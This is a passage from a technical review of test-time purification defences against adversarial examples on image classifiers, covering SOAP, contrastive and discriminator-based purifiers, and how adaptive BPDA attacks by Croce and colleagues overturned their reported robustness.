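To see whether gradient agreement also matters in a deep network, they used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Across the 75 resulting test sets, the average product of the two gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the reduction in errors from test-time training. The correlation was 0.89 for a version that carries its weight changes over from one image to the next. About 80% of test images had a rotation loss below a certain threshold, and the other 20% included most of the misclassified images, so a high rotation loss was a useful warning of errors in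 that setting.

Each point in the correlation is an average over a whole test set, though, so the correlation doesn't show how often the gradients disagree on single images. Fog and blur are also not attacks, so nobody designed them to make an image hard to classify while keeping its rotation easy to predict.

On some ordinary images, too, lowering the auxiliary loss does not improve classification. On frames from videos, test-time training raised accuracy for dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and for ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but left aeroplanes at 70.2%. Many of the aeroplane pictures had black margins on two sides, so a network could predict the rotation from the margins alone. In others the plane was surrounded by sky, and often even a person couldn't have told which way up the picture was. When the auxiliary task is too easy or has no clear answer, its gradients are of little use for classification.

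The inequality also holds for gradients with respect to pixels, but this is not enough to justify SOAP. SOAP takes a few large steps, for which the last term may outweigh the gain. It also uses only the signs of the gradient, which changes the condition. Suppose the classification gradient for three pixels is (3, −2, −2) and the auxiliary gradient is (3, 0.1, 0.1). Their dot product is 8.6, so a small ordinary gradient step would lower the classification loss. The signs of the auxiliary gradient are (1, 1, 1), and their dot product with the classification gradient is −1, so a small step that uses only these signs would raise the classification loss.

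The defender can't check the condition either, because g_cls depends on the true class. The attacker also chooses the image at which the condition has to hold. In the linear illustration, the two gradients agree after an ordinary attack, but after an attack at right angles to v the auxiliary gradient is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a better classification.

Sun and colleagues also consider whether a static model could do the same job. A network that adapts to each input by a fixed procedure is still a fixed function from images to classes, and a large enough family of static models would contain that function. They accept this, but reply that no finite training set would be enough to find a good function in so large a family, whereas test-time training only has to handle the images it is given. Defenders of purification could make the same argument. It gives a reason why test-time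 optimisation might help in deep networks, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### An argument from information

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues defend purification with a different theorem, which compares how much can be known about the class before and after purification. They treat the correct answer to the self-supervised task as a hidden label, Yˢ. A network under attack predicts this label incorrectly, and because it computes the prediction from the attacked image Xₐ, the prediction adds no information beyond what Xₐ already contains. They argue that purification amounts to classifying Xₐ given the correct value of Yˢ.

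The theorem has three premises:

- The classifier does better than chance.
- All n classes are equally common.
- The conditional mutual information I(Y; Yˢ | Xₐ) is positive. In other words, someone who already had the attacked image would learn something more about its true class Y from the correct Yˢ.

The proof then uses Fano's inequality, which connects uncertainty about the class with the lowest possible error rate p:

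H(Y | Xₐ) ≤ H(p) + p·log(n − 1)

The left side is the uncertainty about the class given the image, and H(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. For a classifier that beats chance, the right side grows with p, so less uncertainty about the class permits a lower error rate. With ten classes and 2 bits of remaining uncertainty, no classifier can be more than about 66% accurate. If Yˢ reduced the uncertainty to 1.5 bits, this limit would rise to about 77%.

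Mao and colleagues conclude that purification raises the upper bound on accuracy and does not reduce the lower bound. This doesn't mean that accuracy rises, because a network could score 50% under the upper bound of 66% and 45% under the upper bound of 77%. They support the lower bound by arguing that additional information cannot make accuracy worse. That is true of an ideal predictor that makes the best use of all available information, but a trained network with fixed weights can easily do worse on an altered image.

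The premise about mutual information is hard to satisfy. In the contrastive task, the correct label records which altered copies came from the same image. The defender made the copies, so this label is fixed in advance and carries no information about whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. If Yˢ is this label, the mutual information is zero and the theorem does not apply. If Yˢ instead stands for some structure of the original image that the attack destroyed, it might be informative, but the defender doesn't have it.

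The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, leads to the same difficulty. A purifier computes its output from the attacked image, using fixed weights and perhaps some unrelated random numbers or images, so the output can't contain more information about the true class than the attacked image did. When purification works, it must do so by putting information already in the image into a form the classifier handles better. Whether this happens depends on the particular network, which the theorem doesn't cover.

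Mao and colleagues also tried an auxiliary-aware attack like the one on SOAP, where λ is the weight on keeping the auxiliary loss low. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) of an adversarially trained network under 50-step attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| λ | Purifier off | Purifier on | Change from purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.40 | 54.59 | +2.19 |
| 1 | 55.41 | 56.75 | +1.34 |
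| 4 | 60.80 | 60.81 | +0.01 |
| 10 | 64.58 | 63.68 | −0.90 |

At λ = 4 the attacker cancelled the purifier's benefit, and at λ = 10 purification made the results slightly worse. These rows are direct evidence that a lower auxiliary loss does not always mean a better classification. But the attack also became weaker as λ grew, so accuracy with the purifier on was lowest when the attacker ignored the auxiliary task. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker.

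In the linear illustration, an attacker who considers the auxiliary loss does less damage to the bare classifier but more to the purified one (0.87ε compared with 0.75ε). The experiment shows only the reduced damage to the bare classifier. A deep network may have few directions that damage classification and leave the contrastive loss low, which would favour the defence. Alternatively, the attack may have been inefficient. Mao and colleagues aimed to keep the auxiliary loss at or below the level of natural images, but their objective rewards the attacker for lowering it further, which wastes part of the budget. Like SOAP's version, it is also computed on the image before purification. They repeated the test with 500 steps and got nearly the same results, so a shortage of steps was probably not the problem.

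### Do more tasks make a network harder to attack?

Joint training might protect a network even without a purifier if an attacker has to satisfy several objectives at once. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for networks with one shared encoder and a separate head for each task. It measures vulnerability by the length of the gradient of the average loss over M tasks. If the tasks' gradients are independent, they partly cancel out and the length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so a network with four such tasks would be half as vulnerable as a network with one.

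Tasks on the same image are seldom independent. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, their formula reduces to

vulnerability ∝ √( (1 + (M − 1)·ρ) / M )

With a correlation of 0.5, four tasks reduce vulnerability only to 79% of the level for one task, and adding more tasks cannot reduce it below 71%.

The theorem concerns an attacker who wants all the tasks to fail. An attacker who wants only a wrong class can ignore the other losses, and averaging them does not shorten the classification gradient. With SOAP, the attacker would prefer the auxiliary task to succeed. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on a single task are more effective against that task, and they offer experiments rather than a proof for this case.

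The largest of these experiments used 11 tasks on photographs of indoor scenes, including segmentation, depth estimation and edge detection. They trained a network for each pairing of a main task with an auxiliary task, then attacked only the main task, using 50-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, and the average relative improvement was 10.23%, but the effect varied widely. Adding depth estimation improved segmentation under attack by 45%, while adding reshading, which predicts how a scene looks under new lighting, made one form of depth estimation 17% worse.

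The gains were also small compared with the damage. On street scenes, a 100-step attack on a network trained only for segmentation lowered a standard measure of segmentation quality from 48.6 to about 10. An auxiliary task recovered around 1 point of that drop.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 935 combinations of the same 11 tasks. They confirmed that additional tasks help against ℓ2-bounded attacks. Against ℓ∞-bounded attacks at 8/255, additional tasks did not reliably help, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable at every budget tested above 4/255. With the larger networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than networks trained on that task alone.

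These results contradict each other less than the papers' titles suggest. Mao, Gupta and colleagues ran their 110 comparisons on a small network and at 4/255, where the benefit stops being reliable in the later study. The two groups also used different measures: Mao's group compared performance under attack, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues mainly compared the relative increase in error. If an attack raises one model's error from 10% to 50% and another's from 20% to 50%, the models do equally badly under attack, but the first model's error has grown by 400% and the second's by only 150%. Since an auxiliary task often improves results on clean images, the relative measure can make a multi-task model look more vulnerable than it would in a comparison of performance under attack. Ghamizi and colleagues also report results in each task's usual measure in an appendix. Even so, the benefit depends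 on the norm and the budget, which is enough to reject any general rule that more tasks mean more robustness.

Ghamizi and colleagues propose that the number of tasks matters less than marginal vulnerability, which is how much a model's vulnerability changes when a particular task is added to the others. They tried giving vulnerable tasks less weight in training. This greatly improved robustness against PGD, but the improvement vanished under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, and under an attack they designed to adapt to the task weights. The weighting had apparently made useful gradients harder to find without removing the weakness. SOAP's training also uses a weight for its auxiliary task, so tuning that weight against ordinary PGD could mislead its developers in the same way.

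### Choosing the auxiliary task

Ghamizi and colleagues had more success choosing tasks than weighting them, and they developed ways to predict with little computation which combinations would be robust. *GAT* (2023) combines selected auxiliary tasks with adversarial training and reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. Both approaches aim for a network that withstands attacks by itself, whereas a purifier specifically needs an auxiliary loss whose gradient leads attacked images back to the right class.

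Combining several auxiliary tasks might leave an attacker fewer ways around them. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared networks pretrained to predict rotations, to reassemble shuffled pieces of an image, or to find the piece that belongs in a gap. The networks had different weaknesses under attack, so Chen and colleagues trained one network on all three tasks, adding a loss term that pushed the tasks' input gradients towards right angles to each other. Their highest robust accuracy, 54.64% under 20-step PGD, came instead from combining three networks after adversarial training on classification.

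The linear illustration suggests why auxiliary losses at right angles to each other would also help a purifier. If two such losses are each at 60° to w, an attacker who avoids both can lower the score by only 0.71ε, compared with 0.87ε for one. As before, a static classifier with both directions projected out would do equally well.

More recent work on selecting auxiliary tasks mostly aims to improve accuracy on ordinary data. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) describes a common rule that drops an auxiliary task during training if its gradient points away from the main task's. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate agent to create the auxiliary tasks, and warns that a poor choice can harm the main one. The gradient rule resembles the theorem of Sun and colleagues, but it compares gradients with respect to the weights,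 on training images. To select a task for purification, a developer would have to compare gradients with respect to the pixels, on images from an attacker who is trying to make the gradients disagree.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a second task to detect adversarial inputs rather than purify them. It checks whether an object detector and a segmentation model give consistent outputs for the same image, and recommends which models to pair. Detection doesn't require recovering the right class, but it still relies on attacks disturbing the relation between the tasks. An attacker who could make both models report the same wrong object would evade detection.

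## Why did the first method's reported robustness fail under stronger tests?

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated SOAP in 2022 as one of nine test-time defences. They tested the label-consistency version on the smaller network, using the code and trained model that Shi and colleagues had released. It correctly classified 83.7% of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 3.7% under the new attack, which had the same budget of 8/255 as the original tests. The same network without its purifier scored 0.0% under attack.

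| Attack | Where the attacker computes the gradient | Steps | Accuracy with purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Shi and colleagues | Image before purification | 1 | 51.02 |
| PGD, Shi and colleagues | Image before purification | 20 | 51.42 |
| FGSM, repeated by Croce and colleagues | Image before purification | 1 | 54.5 |
| Auto-PGD, Croce and colleagues | Images produced during purification | 1,000 | 3.7 |

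The repeated FGSM test rules out a faulty copy of the defence as the explanation for the drop.

### An attack on half of the system

Shi and colleagues generated their main attacks against the static model, without accounting for the purifier. These transfer attacks measure how well purification works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Relying on them also made the comparison with adversarial training uneven. An adversarially trained network has no purifier, so PGD attacked the whole defence and left it with 42% accuracy. SOAP's 51% accuracy was measured under an attack on only part of its defence.

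The auxiliary-aware attack changed the objective but still scored each image before purification. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such an objective inconsistent, because even maximising it perfectly may not produce a successful attack. Suppose an attacker has two candidate images. The bare network confidently misclassifies the first, which has a low auxiliary loss, but the few changes the purifier makes are enough to restore the right class. The bare network classifies the second correctly, but the purifier pushes it into a wrong class. The objective scores the first image higher, even though only the second causes an error in the complete system.

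Mistakes like this were common. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though the developers had tested almost all of them with some adaptive attack. They advise including any preprocessing in the attack and avoiding extra loss terms unless they are necessary, but the auxiliary-aware test left out the preprocessing and added a loss term.

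Croce and colleagues reject a similar argument about a defence by Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), which corrects a network's internal activations at test time. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the corrections towards zero. Croce and colleagues reply that the defence might fail even when the corrections are not zero. Likewise, an attacker of SOAP only needs an image that is misclassified after purification, even if the purifier changes it.

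Croce and colleagues' test of that defence also shows how much the choice of target can matter. With a budget of 2/255, a 20-step PGD attack on the bare network left the defended network with 34.5% accuracy. A 20-step PGD attack using an approximate gradient for the defended network left it with 9.5%. Switching to Auto-PGD lowered accuracy only a little further, to 5.6%. For SOAP they changed the target, the algorithm and the number of steps together, and they don't report how much each contributed.

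### Finding a gradient through the purifier

An attacker targeting the complete system has to estimate how changes to the pixels of the unpurified image affect the final classification loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes how some defences make this estimation hard without making the classifier more secure. In a defence with obfuscated gradients, following the gradient does not raise the loss effectively, so a standard attack fails even though adversarial examples exist.

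The paper names three causes of obfuscated gradients. The defence may contain operations whose gradient is missing or misleading, it may use random numbers that change the gradient from one run to the next, or it may pass the image through so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences the paper surveyed had obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Shi and colleagues compared their method with PixelDefend but don't cite this paper, whose attacks had already broken PixelDefend.

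SOAP's label-consistency purifier always uses the same flip and crop, so it is deterministic. Its gradient is misleading mainly because each purification step uses only the signs of the auxiliary gradient. For example, a single step of 4 lowers a pixel from 104 to 100 if the auxiliary gradient is positive. If the attacker raises the original value to 105 and the gradient stays positive, the purified value is 101, so input and output both rise by 1. But if the gradient turns negative when the attacker reaches 106, the purifier raises the pixel to 110, so the last increase of 1 in the input raises the output by 9.

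The derivative of this relationship equals 1 on both sides of the jump, so it doesn't reveal the jump. The same is true of the full five-step procedure, except that the derivative can be zero for pixels that have reached the limit of the colour range. SOAP's choice among eleven purification budgets adds more jumps, because a tiny change to the image can change which budget is selected and move many pixels at once. Exact differentiation would therefore give an attacker little useful information about what the purifier will do.

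*Obfuscated Gradients* introduced a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the real defence to find its output, but replaces the difficult component with a simpler function when computing the gradient. A purifier changes an image only slightly, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. With π for the purifier and F for the classifier, this gives

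∇ₓ F(π(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ F(u), evaluated at u = π(x)

In BPDA, the attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses it to change the original one. Each step is inexact, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attacker must still run the real purifier in the forward pass. If the identity replaces it in both the forward and backward passes, the purifier disappears from the calculation and the attack targets only the static model. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that this was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

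The identity version of BPDA considers only the final purified image, and Croce and colleagues note that it can be weak against a purifier that takes many steps. For SOAP, they instead averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images that the purifier produces. Suppose that at five successive images the classification loss has gradients of +0.3, +0.2, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 for one pixel. An attacker who uses only the last image would lower the pixel, but one who uses the average, +0.14, would raise it.

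The average steers all the images on the purifier's path towards misclassification. This probably helps the attack because a small change to the input can make the purifier jump to a different path. An attack fitted to one final image may then fail, but if images all along the path are misclassified, the purifier has fewer correctly classified images to reach.

The 3.7% is valid even though the attack used an approximate gradient, because the approximation only guides the search for adversarial examples. The evaluator runs the real purifier and classifier on the resulting image and checks the predicted class to decide whether the attack succeeded. An inaccurate gradient can make a defence look too strong by causing the attacker to miss adversarial examples, but every error the attacker finds is a real error within the stated budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, so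 the lowest valid measurement is the closest to the truth.

### A warning in the original results

The original results already contained a sign that the attacks were too weak. PGD takes 20 steps to FGSM's one, so it should lower accuracy more. It did so on the smaller network without the purifier, leaving 0.15% accuracy compared with FGSM's 22.81%. But when the same network used the label-consistency purifier, PGD did no more damage than FGSM, leaving 51.42% accuracy compared with 51.02%.

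Shi and colleagues tested SOAP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two networks and two auxiliary tasks, and FGSM did more damage than PGD in six of the eight combinations. A difference of 0.4 points in only one of them would have meant little. The largest gap was 6 points, on CIFAR-100 with the larger network and label consistency. PGD did more damage, as expected, in the two tests on handwritten digits and against PixelDefend and PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

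*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats a single-step attack that beats an iterative one as a likely sign of an error in the iterative attack. It also points out that FGSM wasn't designed as a strong test. The usual explanation is that the iterative attack gets stuck in a local optimum, but that doesn't fit SOAP well, because PGD almost always succeeded on the bare network it was attacking.

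A more likely explanation is that PGD's changes were too closely fitted to that network. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) argues that iterative attacks can overfit to a network's parameters, so they transfer less well than single-step attacks. It also argues that simple operations such as resizing may destroy the changes these iterative attacks make. A purifier likewise alters the image before the network classifies it, which could disrupt PGD, which is iterative, more than FGSM, which takes a single step. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues tested this explanation on SOAP.

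### Attacks that stop at the boundary

On the smaller network with label consistency, SOAP scored highest against the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, and it also beat adversarial training by the widest margins on them. These two attacks may be the easiest for a purifier to undo.

Unlike PGD, these attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. As Tramèr and colleagues describe it, the Carlini–Wagner attack maximises

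L(x′, y) − λ·‖x′ − x‖

and searches for the value of λ that gives the smallest successful change. On the smaller label-consistency network, it always found a successful change shorter than 2, the limit that Shi and colleagues had set. Once it has found such a change, the attack has no reason to use the rest of the budget, so the image typically ends up just past the decision boundary, the line between the right class and a wrong one. A slight alteration can carry it back.

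No one seems to have measured how far SOAP's adversarial images lay from the boundary, so this explanation of its scores remains an inference, but work on another defence supports it. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) used the Carlini–Wagner attack to alter an image of a handwritten 0 so that a network classified it as other digits. They then sampled 10,000 random points around each altered image, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the altered images, the network classified the majority of these points as 0.

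Cao and Gong turned this into a defence that classifies an image by a majority vote over random points around it. The defence cut the success rate of targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, from 100% to below 7% on CIFAR-10 and below 20% on digits. But when the attacker doubled the size of the change by moving further in the same direction, the success rate on digits rose to as much as 64%. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) similarly describes how adversarial images normally lie very close to the boundary, but move away from it when the attacker also tries to make them withstand random noise.

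If random noise, which contains no information about the attack, can undo many of these adversarial images, then a purifier's success against them is weak evidence that its auxiliary task moves images in the right direction. SOAP's lower DeepFool score on the larger network is consistent with this, since DeepFool found a change shorter than 2 for only 28% of images on that network.

Whatever the reason for the high scores, simple geometry shows that they are far from the worst case. Shi and colleagues' PGD attack could change each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of such a change is at most

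(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

This is below the limit of 2 for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, so an attacker with that limit could use any of the PGD images. SOAP's true accuracy under the Euclidean limit therefore can't exceed the 51% it scored under PGD, even though it scored 74% and 75% under the two Euclidean attacks. By the same reasoning, it can't exceed 3.7% on the 1,000 images that Croce and colleagues used.

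### What the purifier cost

SOAP's 110 forward and backward passes per image made it the slowest of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues measured. It took 518 times as long as its static model, while the other eight took between 2 and 407 times as long as theirs. The exact ratios depend on the hardware and the code, but no reasonable implementation would make 110 passes as fast as one.

Shi and colleagues' training settings allow a rough comparison between the computation that SOAP saves in training and the computation that purification adds. They trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 200 epochs, or complete passes through the data. In each epoch, PGD adversarial training needs 8 gradient computations per image and label consistency needs 2, so SOAP saves about 60 million in total. Purification needs 110 per image, so it uses up that saving after about 550,000 images. A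 busy online service could process that many in a day, but a laboratory prototype might never do so.

The extra computation also makes a defence harder to test. An attack that runs the whole purifier at each of 1,000 steps needs about 110,000 forward and backward passes for one image, which discourages the kind of test that revealed SOAP's weakness. Croce and colleagues suggest that computationally heavy purification could become an advantage if it required even more computation from the attacker. However, the defender has to purify every image that arrives, whereas an attacker only has to process the images worth attacking and can reuse an adversarial image that works.

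### How far the refutation reaches

The result refutes the claimed robustness of the model that Croce and colleagues tested. The fall from 51% to 3.7% is far too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way with 1,000 images. The remaining 3.7% is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might reduce it to zero, so it does not establish that purification gives even that much protection.

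Croce and colleagues tested only one version of SOAP, on one small network. They didn't attack the versions that use rotation prediction or reconstruction, or the larger network, which may behave differently. With label consistency as the auxiliary task and purification turned off, the larger network had 59% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 23% for the smaller one, although PGD reduced the larger network's accuracy to under 4%.

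The same method of attack could still be used on the versions that don't use label consistency, because it needs only the classifier and the purifier's output images, which those versions also have. Nobody can say in advance how much accuracy they would keep. No stronger test has refuted their original scores, but those scores came from the same kinds of test that missed the weakness here, so they are no longer good evidence of robustness.

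As *Obfuscated Gradients* points out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack breaks the defence. Shi and colleagues' evidence fell far short of that standard. But breaking one purifier doesn't prove that every auxiliary task must fail. Such a proof would have to show that an attacker can always find an image within the budget that is misclassified after purification, whatever the auxiliary loss and however the developer trained the network. Croce and colleagues say that their results do not challenge the whole idea of optimising at test time.

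Shi and colleagues appear not to have published a reply, and no independent group seems to have repeated the attack. A later paper, *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, lists SOAP among the methods vulnerable to BPDA, but it relies on earlier work and adds no new test. The evidence against SOAP therefore comes from a single evaluation. That evaluation is fairly strong because Croce and colleagues used the original code and model, approximately reproduced the original result, and released their attack code.

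SOAP's purifier also had an unusually hard job because it had to provide nearly all of the defence's robustness. Joint training on ordinary noisy images left the smaller network with almost none of its own. SOAP's failure therefore leaves open whether an auxiliary task could add some protection to a network that adversarial training has already made robust.

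## Can the auxiliary task be added to a model that is already trained?

In proposing AID-Purifier in 2021, Hwang and colleagues objected that SOAP cannot be added to an already trained classifier, because it requires joint training with the auxiliary task. Of the four earlier purifiers they compared, only SOAP had this limitation. The most robust classifiers come from lengthy adversarial training, and a developer who wanted to add SOAP to one of them would have to retrain the classifier.

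An adversarially trained classifier may reach 50% or 60% robust accuracy on its own, so a purifier is only worth adding if the two together score higher than that under an attack that targets both.

### A contrastive task on frozen features

The contrastive defence of Mao and colleagues, which they call a reverse attack, does not change the classifier's weights. They add a new network of two fully connected layers, which takes as input the features that the classifier computes just before its class scores. Only this new network is trained on the auxiliary task, using clean images without labels.

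The training procedure makes altered copies of each image by random cropping and by changing the colours. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. The head turns each copy into a list of numbers, z, and the loss for a positive pair i and j is

L_aux = −log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The sum covers the copy's partner and all its negatives. The temperature τ, which Mao and colleagues set to 0.2, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of four negatives, the loss is about 0.07. If an attack lowers the partner's similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.43.

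To purify an image, the defence adds a little random noise and takes 40 gradient steps to lower this loss. The total change may reach 16/255, twice the attacker's budget. The method still needs the classifier's internal features, gradients through the whole classifier, and other images at test time to form the negative pairs. Training the head requires a large set of clean images but no attacked ones.

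Mao and colleagues attached the purifier to six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of these, Semi-SL, had also learned from unlabelled images. Its accuracy rose from 60.90% to 63.83% under a 200-step Carlini–Wagner attack and, surprisingly, much more under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, from 60.22% to 67.79%. Croce and colleagues traced the larger gain to a detail of the software. When AutoAttack fails to fool the classifier without the purifier, it returns the original image. It failed on about 60% of the images here, so most of the supposedly attacked images were clean. When Croce and colleagues tested another purifier, Hedge Defense, they replaced these originals with the strongest failed attempts, and the measured accuracy fell from 69.2% to 65.9%.

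Mao and colleagues based their "lose-lose" argument on an attack that penalised the auxiliary loss. They also described an attacker who alternates between running the purifier and adjusting the attack to the result, but set this option aside because alternating optimisation gives unstable gradients. Their remaining experiments attacked only the static classifier.

Croce and colleagues used essentially the option that Mao and colleagues had set aside. They first reproduced the original result, getting 63.9% accuracy with an attack on the static model. They then applied BPDA to the complete defence, averaging each gradient over 16 runs (expectation over transformation) because the purifier uses random noise and random crops. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the classifier without the purifier. The one-point difference could be chance, and Croce and colleagues had to use batches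 of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have weakened the defence. Even so, the purifier's apparent gain disappeared, and classification took 407 times as long.

The batch matters because the released code draws its negative pairs from the other images in the batch, which the attacker has also changed. Croce and colleagues wrote a version that uses separate negatives hidden from the attacker. Hiding them should have helped the defender, but the purifier no longer improved on the static model, even under transfer attacks. The original gain therefore seems to have depended on comparing each attacked image with other attacked images, which an ordinary service would rarely have.

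The contrastive task also repairs few images when the frozen classifier is not itself robust. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, attached the purifier to a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 0% to 16%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 75%. SOAP reached 51% under a comparable attack. It used a different network, but the gap suggests that joint training made the auxiliary gradient more useful, at least against attackers who ignored the purifier.

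### A discriminator trained on attacks

AID-Purifier replaces the self-supervised task with attack detection. It attaches a small discriminator network to the classifier to estimate the probability that an image is adversarial, then changes the image to lower that probability.

To train the discriminator, Hwang and colleagues run PGD against the particular classifier and record the change it makes to each training image. They multiply this change by a fixed factor to get an exaggerated attack, then pick a random point on the line between the clean image and the exaggerated one. The discriminator's target is the point's position on that line, from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the exaggerated one. For example, if PGD raises a pixel from 100 to 108 and the factor is 2, the exaggerated value is 116. A quarter of the way along, the pixel is 104 and the target is 0.25. Purification proceeds in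 steps, so the discriminator has to give useful gradients for half-cleaned images as well as fully attacked ones.

Like SOAP, the purifier takes about ten signed gradient steps at test time, but it lowers the estimated probability of an attack instead of the auxiliary loss. The discriminator averages each feature map over the whole image before using it, which keeps the discriminator small. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator trained in 15 minutes and the purifier took 0.59 seconds per image, compared with 1,056 minutes and about 40 seconds for PixelDefend.

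The first results showed that AID-Purifier needs a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the worst white-box attack from 0% to only 1.35% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 51.64% to 52.65% for an adversarially trained one. The gain was much larger on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where accuracy rose from 22.63% to 49.85%. Hwang and colleagues also tried an attack that combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output, but it did no better than the ordinary attack. Like the auxiliary-aware attack on SOAP, the combined attack left out the purification steps.

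Using BPDA, Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with AID-Purifier to 43.8%. Without AID-Purifier, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 49.3%, so the add-on had made it easier to attack. One possible reason is that the purifier also changes the image. An attacker who can steer those changes can add them to their own and push the image further from the original than the stated limit allows.

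On SVHN the purifier did help, raising accuracy from the static model's 10.5% to 29.1%, though a longer attack with more restarts lowered this to 25.0%. But the static model was weak. AID-Purifier reportedly raised its accuracy on clean images by 22 points, which would hardly be possible with a well-trained classifier. Croce and colleagues say that standard adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy, so a developer with the weak model would gain more by training it properly than by adding a purifier that makes it 40 times slower.

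### Filling in hidden patches

A network can predict rotations or match altered copies while ignoring much of an image's detail. Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, argue that this makes such tasks too insensitive to small attacks. Their method, DRAM, uses a masked autoencoder, which is trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. Its loss is the squared error on those patches. The purifier adjusts the image by PGD to lower this loss.

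Tsai and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about a million clean photographs from ImageNet. It needs no attacked images and doesn't use the classifier's features or gradients, so the same autoencoder can serve different classifiers. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of contrastive and rotation-based purifiers on ImageNet, with attacks of 8/255.

| Classifier and attack | No purifier | Contrastive | Rotation | Masked autoencoder |
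|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, FGSM | 6.39 | 9.46 | 11.40 | 20.54 |
| Ordinary training, PGD | 0.00 | 1.89 | 1.47 | 21.34 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 24.95 | 24.19 | 22.57 | 25.43 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 20.38 | 20.33 | 19.94 | 23.21 |

The same experiments show that an auxiliary loss can rise clearly under attack even when its gradient is little help in reversing the damage, a distinction SOAP's reasoning does not make. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 20% of clean data, the rotation loss detected 90% of PGD attacks at 8/255 and the masked autoencoder detected 91%. But lowering the rotation loss brought the ordinary classifier to only 1.47% accuracy, while lowering the autoencoder's loss brought it to 21.34%.

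The benefit was small on the adversarially trained classifier, at about 3 points under PGD and half a point under FGSM. Tsai and colleagues' adaptive attack used the same kind of penalty as Mao and colleagues', but with the autoencoder's loss instead of the contrastive loss. The attack became weaker as the penalty grew, so they concluded that DRAM withstands informed attackers. But they did not attack through the repair steps, so these gains rest on the kind of evidence that had already misled researchers about SOAP, AID-Purifier and the contrastive defence.

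### Using only the classifier's own outputs

A purifier doesn't need an auxiliary network if it uses the class probabilities that the classifier already produces. The simplest example is the anti-adversary defence of Alfarra and colleagues (2022), which changes an image to make the classifier more confident in the class it first predicted. The defence needs no training, extra data or attacked images, and it takes only two steps.

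As Croce and colleagues point out, raising the confidence of a prediction does not change the prediction, so the defence cannot correct errors and can only make attacks harder to compute. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 55% probability of being a cat and 45% of being a dog. The purifier raises the cat probability to nearly 100%. It is still nearly 100% after small changes to the pixels, so an attacker who watches the loss sees no progress until the original cat probability drops below 50% and the output switches to "dog".

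Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted class, and measured 66.6% both with and without the purifier. Attacks computed on the static model and transferred to the defended one lowered both figures to 63.7%.

Hedge Defense, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to change wrong predictions. It looks for a change δ that maximises the classification loss summed over all K classes:

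max over δ of Σₖ L(f(x + δ), k), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

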